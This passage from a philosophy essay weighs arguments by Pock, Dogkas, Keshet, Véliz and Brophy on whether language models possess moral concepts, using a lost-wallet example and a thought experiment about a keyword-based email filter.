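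On this theory, values such as fairness are social objects, formed over a long history in which people with different points of view have argued, written and acted. Pock and colleagues call a society's whole system of meanings the social totality, and they think all written text, taken together, is a very good model of it. A network that learns the statistical structure of this text therefore learns the connections that make up the concept of fairness. It does not need a body, because what people share about fairness is mostly in language. Pock and colleagues add that written ideals are a better guide to what is good than people's conduct, because people have often done terrible things in the name of good values.

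Pock and colleagues count the network's ability to speak as Silas in its favour, because societies contain conflicting moral views and a model that could voice only one would have grasped less of morality. They think posttraining removes some of the moral systems in the network and leaves the values of its developers.

This argument helps explain how text alone could teach a network which moral conclusions follow from which. It also fits the finding that pretrained models already represent care and loyalty differently. But it does not separate the concept of wrongness from the concept of what people call wrong. A network could learn every connection that people make between moral words and still represent those connections only as ones that other people make. For a communal internalist, it might be enough that the people who wrote the text cared about wrongdoing, but that will not satisfy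 anyone who requires the model's own verdicts to guide its conduct.

Pock and colleagues consider the objection that any meaning in a model's output comes from us. They reply that we also ascribe meaning to other people, so the objection would lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. This reply is too hasty, because we believe that other people would have the thoughts we ascribe to them even if nobody ascribed them. The objection is that a model's output is more like a sign on a wall, which means nothing without readers.

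Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, develops that objection into a theory by adapting non-cognitivism. On this theory, a model's moral statements express the attitudes of the people who wrote its training text, and the model only reproduces the statistical average of those attitudes. The statements therefore have moral meaning, even though nothing in the model has a moral view.

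Silas is a problem for this theory because his opinion about wallets is far from average. Dogkas could reply that the prompt selects whose attitudes the model averages. But the model would then need to track whose attitudes it was expressing and apply them to cases those people never discussed. That would make it less like the "statistical mirror" he describes.

Millière and Buckner discuss a similar difficulty for linguists and philosophers who think a model's words inherit their meaning from human writing. Models can apparently introduce new names for things, and no earlier use could give those names their meaning. Suppose a model coined a word for the wrong of selling a dead friend's voicemails and used it consistently when giving advice. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who think models' words get their meaning from human text, suggest that we could attribute intentions to a model if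 doing so best explained its behaviour. Something in the model, and not only its text, would then be a candidate for having the concept.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model's outputs are nobody's commitments. The program that runs a model usually draws each token at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, so a user who asks twice about the wallet may get two different verdicts. Keshet argues that this random draw is no more a choice than the roll of a die. A model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another write a justification for breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

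Keshet concludes that models are not morally responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires the ability to make commitments. He thinks this ability requires having thoughts that are about something for the thinker herself and being able to regard one's actions as one's own. To explain the first requirement, he compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but the thermometer is only faulty if the temperature is not 22°C, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. He thinks a language model is like the thermometer.

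This argument depends on whether a model's states are about anything and whether the model can regard its actions as its own. Randomness matters little to it. A developer can set a model to pick the most probable token every time, and nobody would say that this enabled the model to choose. Keshet himself says free will does not depend on randomness or its absence.

Of these requirements, only the one that a being's states be about something matters for moral concepts. A being that could not regard its actions as its own would be a poor candidate for blame, but it might still think that an act was wrong. If its states were not about anything, it could not think about wrongness at all. So if the comparison with the thermometer holds, it rules out moral concepts as well as moral responsibility.

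A functionalist would answer that what a state is about depends on its role. Keshet replies that matching people's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But conceptual role semantics also requires the states between input and output to interact in the right ways.

According to Millière and Buckner, many philosophers hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it that the system uses. To allow for mistakes, these philosophers usually add that the state must have the function of carrying that information. It can acquire this function through a history of selection. If a frog's brain state evolved to detect flies, for example, it misrepresents a bee that triggers it. Training also favours some internal states over others, so by this standard a model could be mistaken about an act.

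It is less clear what function training gives a model's moral representations. If human raters reward answers they approve of, the state behind a verdict of "wrong" might function to track what raters disapprove of. The model would then be mistaken when it misjudged the raters, and its concept would be the one in inverted commas. To rule this out, researchers would need cases where raters tend to approve of something that is wrong by the standards the model applies elsewhere.

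The answer also depends on whether the candidate is the network or the assistant. Keshet's two statements about promises could come from different characters, as the two verdicts on the wallet do. In that case, the network would not be committed to either statement, but the assistant might still be committed to one. An examiner could show the assistant both statements, ask which it accepts, and then see whether it keeps to its answer.

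### Whether feeling is necessary

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity, insulting people and apologising without ever feeling sympathy, guilt or pain. Véliz argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are not moral agents for the same reason.

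Véliz thinks that we need some experience of pleasure and pain to understand what it means to harm or benefit someone. If a person asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the person's reason, since it has never felt pain. For a being without feelings, values could only be items on a list, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. We don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. The ability to feel is not enough for moral agency, however, because psychopaths can feel pain but may lack the moral emotions that agency requires.

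The foot example shows at most that a zombie does not fully understand pain. Much wrongdoing, such as secretly breaking a promise to someone who has died, causes no pain. But Véliz could reply that a zombie also fails to understand what it is for anything to matter. This stronger objection resembles the claim that a woman blind from birth does not fully understand "red".

Véliz also agrees with Hume that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without feelings. By definition, though, a zombie returns a lost wallet whenever a person in its position would, and lacks only the experience of being moved to do so. A motivational internalist who requires moral judgements to influence conduct can therefore accept that the zombie makes them, unless they also think the motivation must be felt.

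Some of Véliz's remarks about algorithms fit older software better than language models. She wrote that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But users can now change a model's verdict by explaining that the owner left the wallet as a gift. Véliz could still deny that the model treats this as a reason. If treating something as a reason requires feeling, current models probably don't do this, since Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that these models are unlikely to be conscious.

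She also has a practical concern that blaming algorithms for the harm they cause may let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a model a moral agent, but it has no bearing on whether a model has moral concepts, because a company could be fully responsible for a model even if the model understood what "wrong" means.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) assumes that language models have no moral agency or understanding, and asks when they are nevertheless fit for morally important work, such as driving a bus. He proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context, resistance to manipulation, openness to correction and "moral imagination". He anticipates the objection that a model meeting these criteria would be faking morality. He compares such a model to an actor who portrays virtue without having any, and accepts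 this as long as the actor reliably behaves as a virtuous person would.

These criteria do not test for concept possession. Brophy allows a model to give a "sound confabulation", a good justification that may not reflect how the model reached its decision, whereas the strong version of the application test requires the reasons to be the real basis of the verdict. Nor does having the concept make someone fit to drive the bus, since a villain could know exactly what "wrong" means.

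Moral imagination is the exception, because it seems to require a moral concept. Brophy imagines a model trained on texts from the American South before the Civil War, which might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape from slavery. A model with moral imagination would criticise the norm instead, and to do so it would have to distinguish what is wrong from what the people around it call wrong.

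### A filter that acts on its labels

If feeling is not necessary, judging a model by its dispositions may seem too generous. Suppose an email filter's only rule is to label any message containing "nobody has found your wallet" as "wrong" and to block every message with that label. The filter would get a perfect score on the test that compares refusals with verdicts, and its label causes the refusals, but the filter clearly does not have the concept of wrongness.

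It lacks flexibility. The finder can get past it by writing "your wallet hasn't turned up", while an honest clerk who has searched the lost property office cannot send his message. Adding rules would help only up to a point. Véliz gives the example of a programmer who tells an algorithm not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The programmer then has to add an exception for vaccinating children. However many exceptions the programmer adds, the algorithm still follows a stand-in for morality, which may fail in a case that nobody foresaw. A flexible system would sort new cases by what makes them wrong, and so would meet the strong version of the application test.

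Behaviour alone cannot show that a system is flexible in this way. Millière and Buckner describe Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic database. A filter with a large enough list could handle every possible message about wallets in the same way. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps that depend on particular contents, such as continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from procedures that work the same way whatever their subject. The filter would have only steps of the first kind, whereas someone who understands deception can apply the same reasoning to wallets, wills and exam results.

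A general procedure is not enough either, since a very short program can apply a rule of logic to any subject. The label also needs inferential connections. In the filter, the label "wrong" only stops the message from going out. The filter does not infer that the same lie would be wrong by telephone, that the finder owes the owner the wallet, or that the finder should apologise if he has already lied. Nor can it withdraw the label on learning that nobody has been deceived. With so few connections, the label could just as well be called "spam". If researchers found an unnamed state in a language model that had all these connections and also guided the model's advice and conduct, they would have a reason to call it a representation of wrongness.

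A system can meet these requirements to different degrees, so an engineer could improve the filter one rule at a time without any single rule giving it the concept. If the filter became flexible enough and had enough of the right connections, a functionalist would have to accept that it understood "wrong", even though programmers had written every rule by hand. Brophy doubts that rule-based systems could get that far in practice, because they handle context and unusual cases badly.

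The simple filter would also block a chapter of the novel in which Silas writes to the owner, because it contains the forbidden words. Anyone who understands why the message is wrong can see that the chapter deceives nobody.
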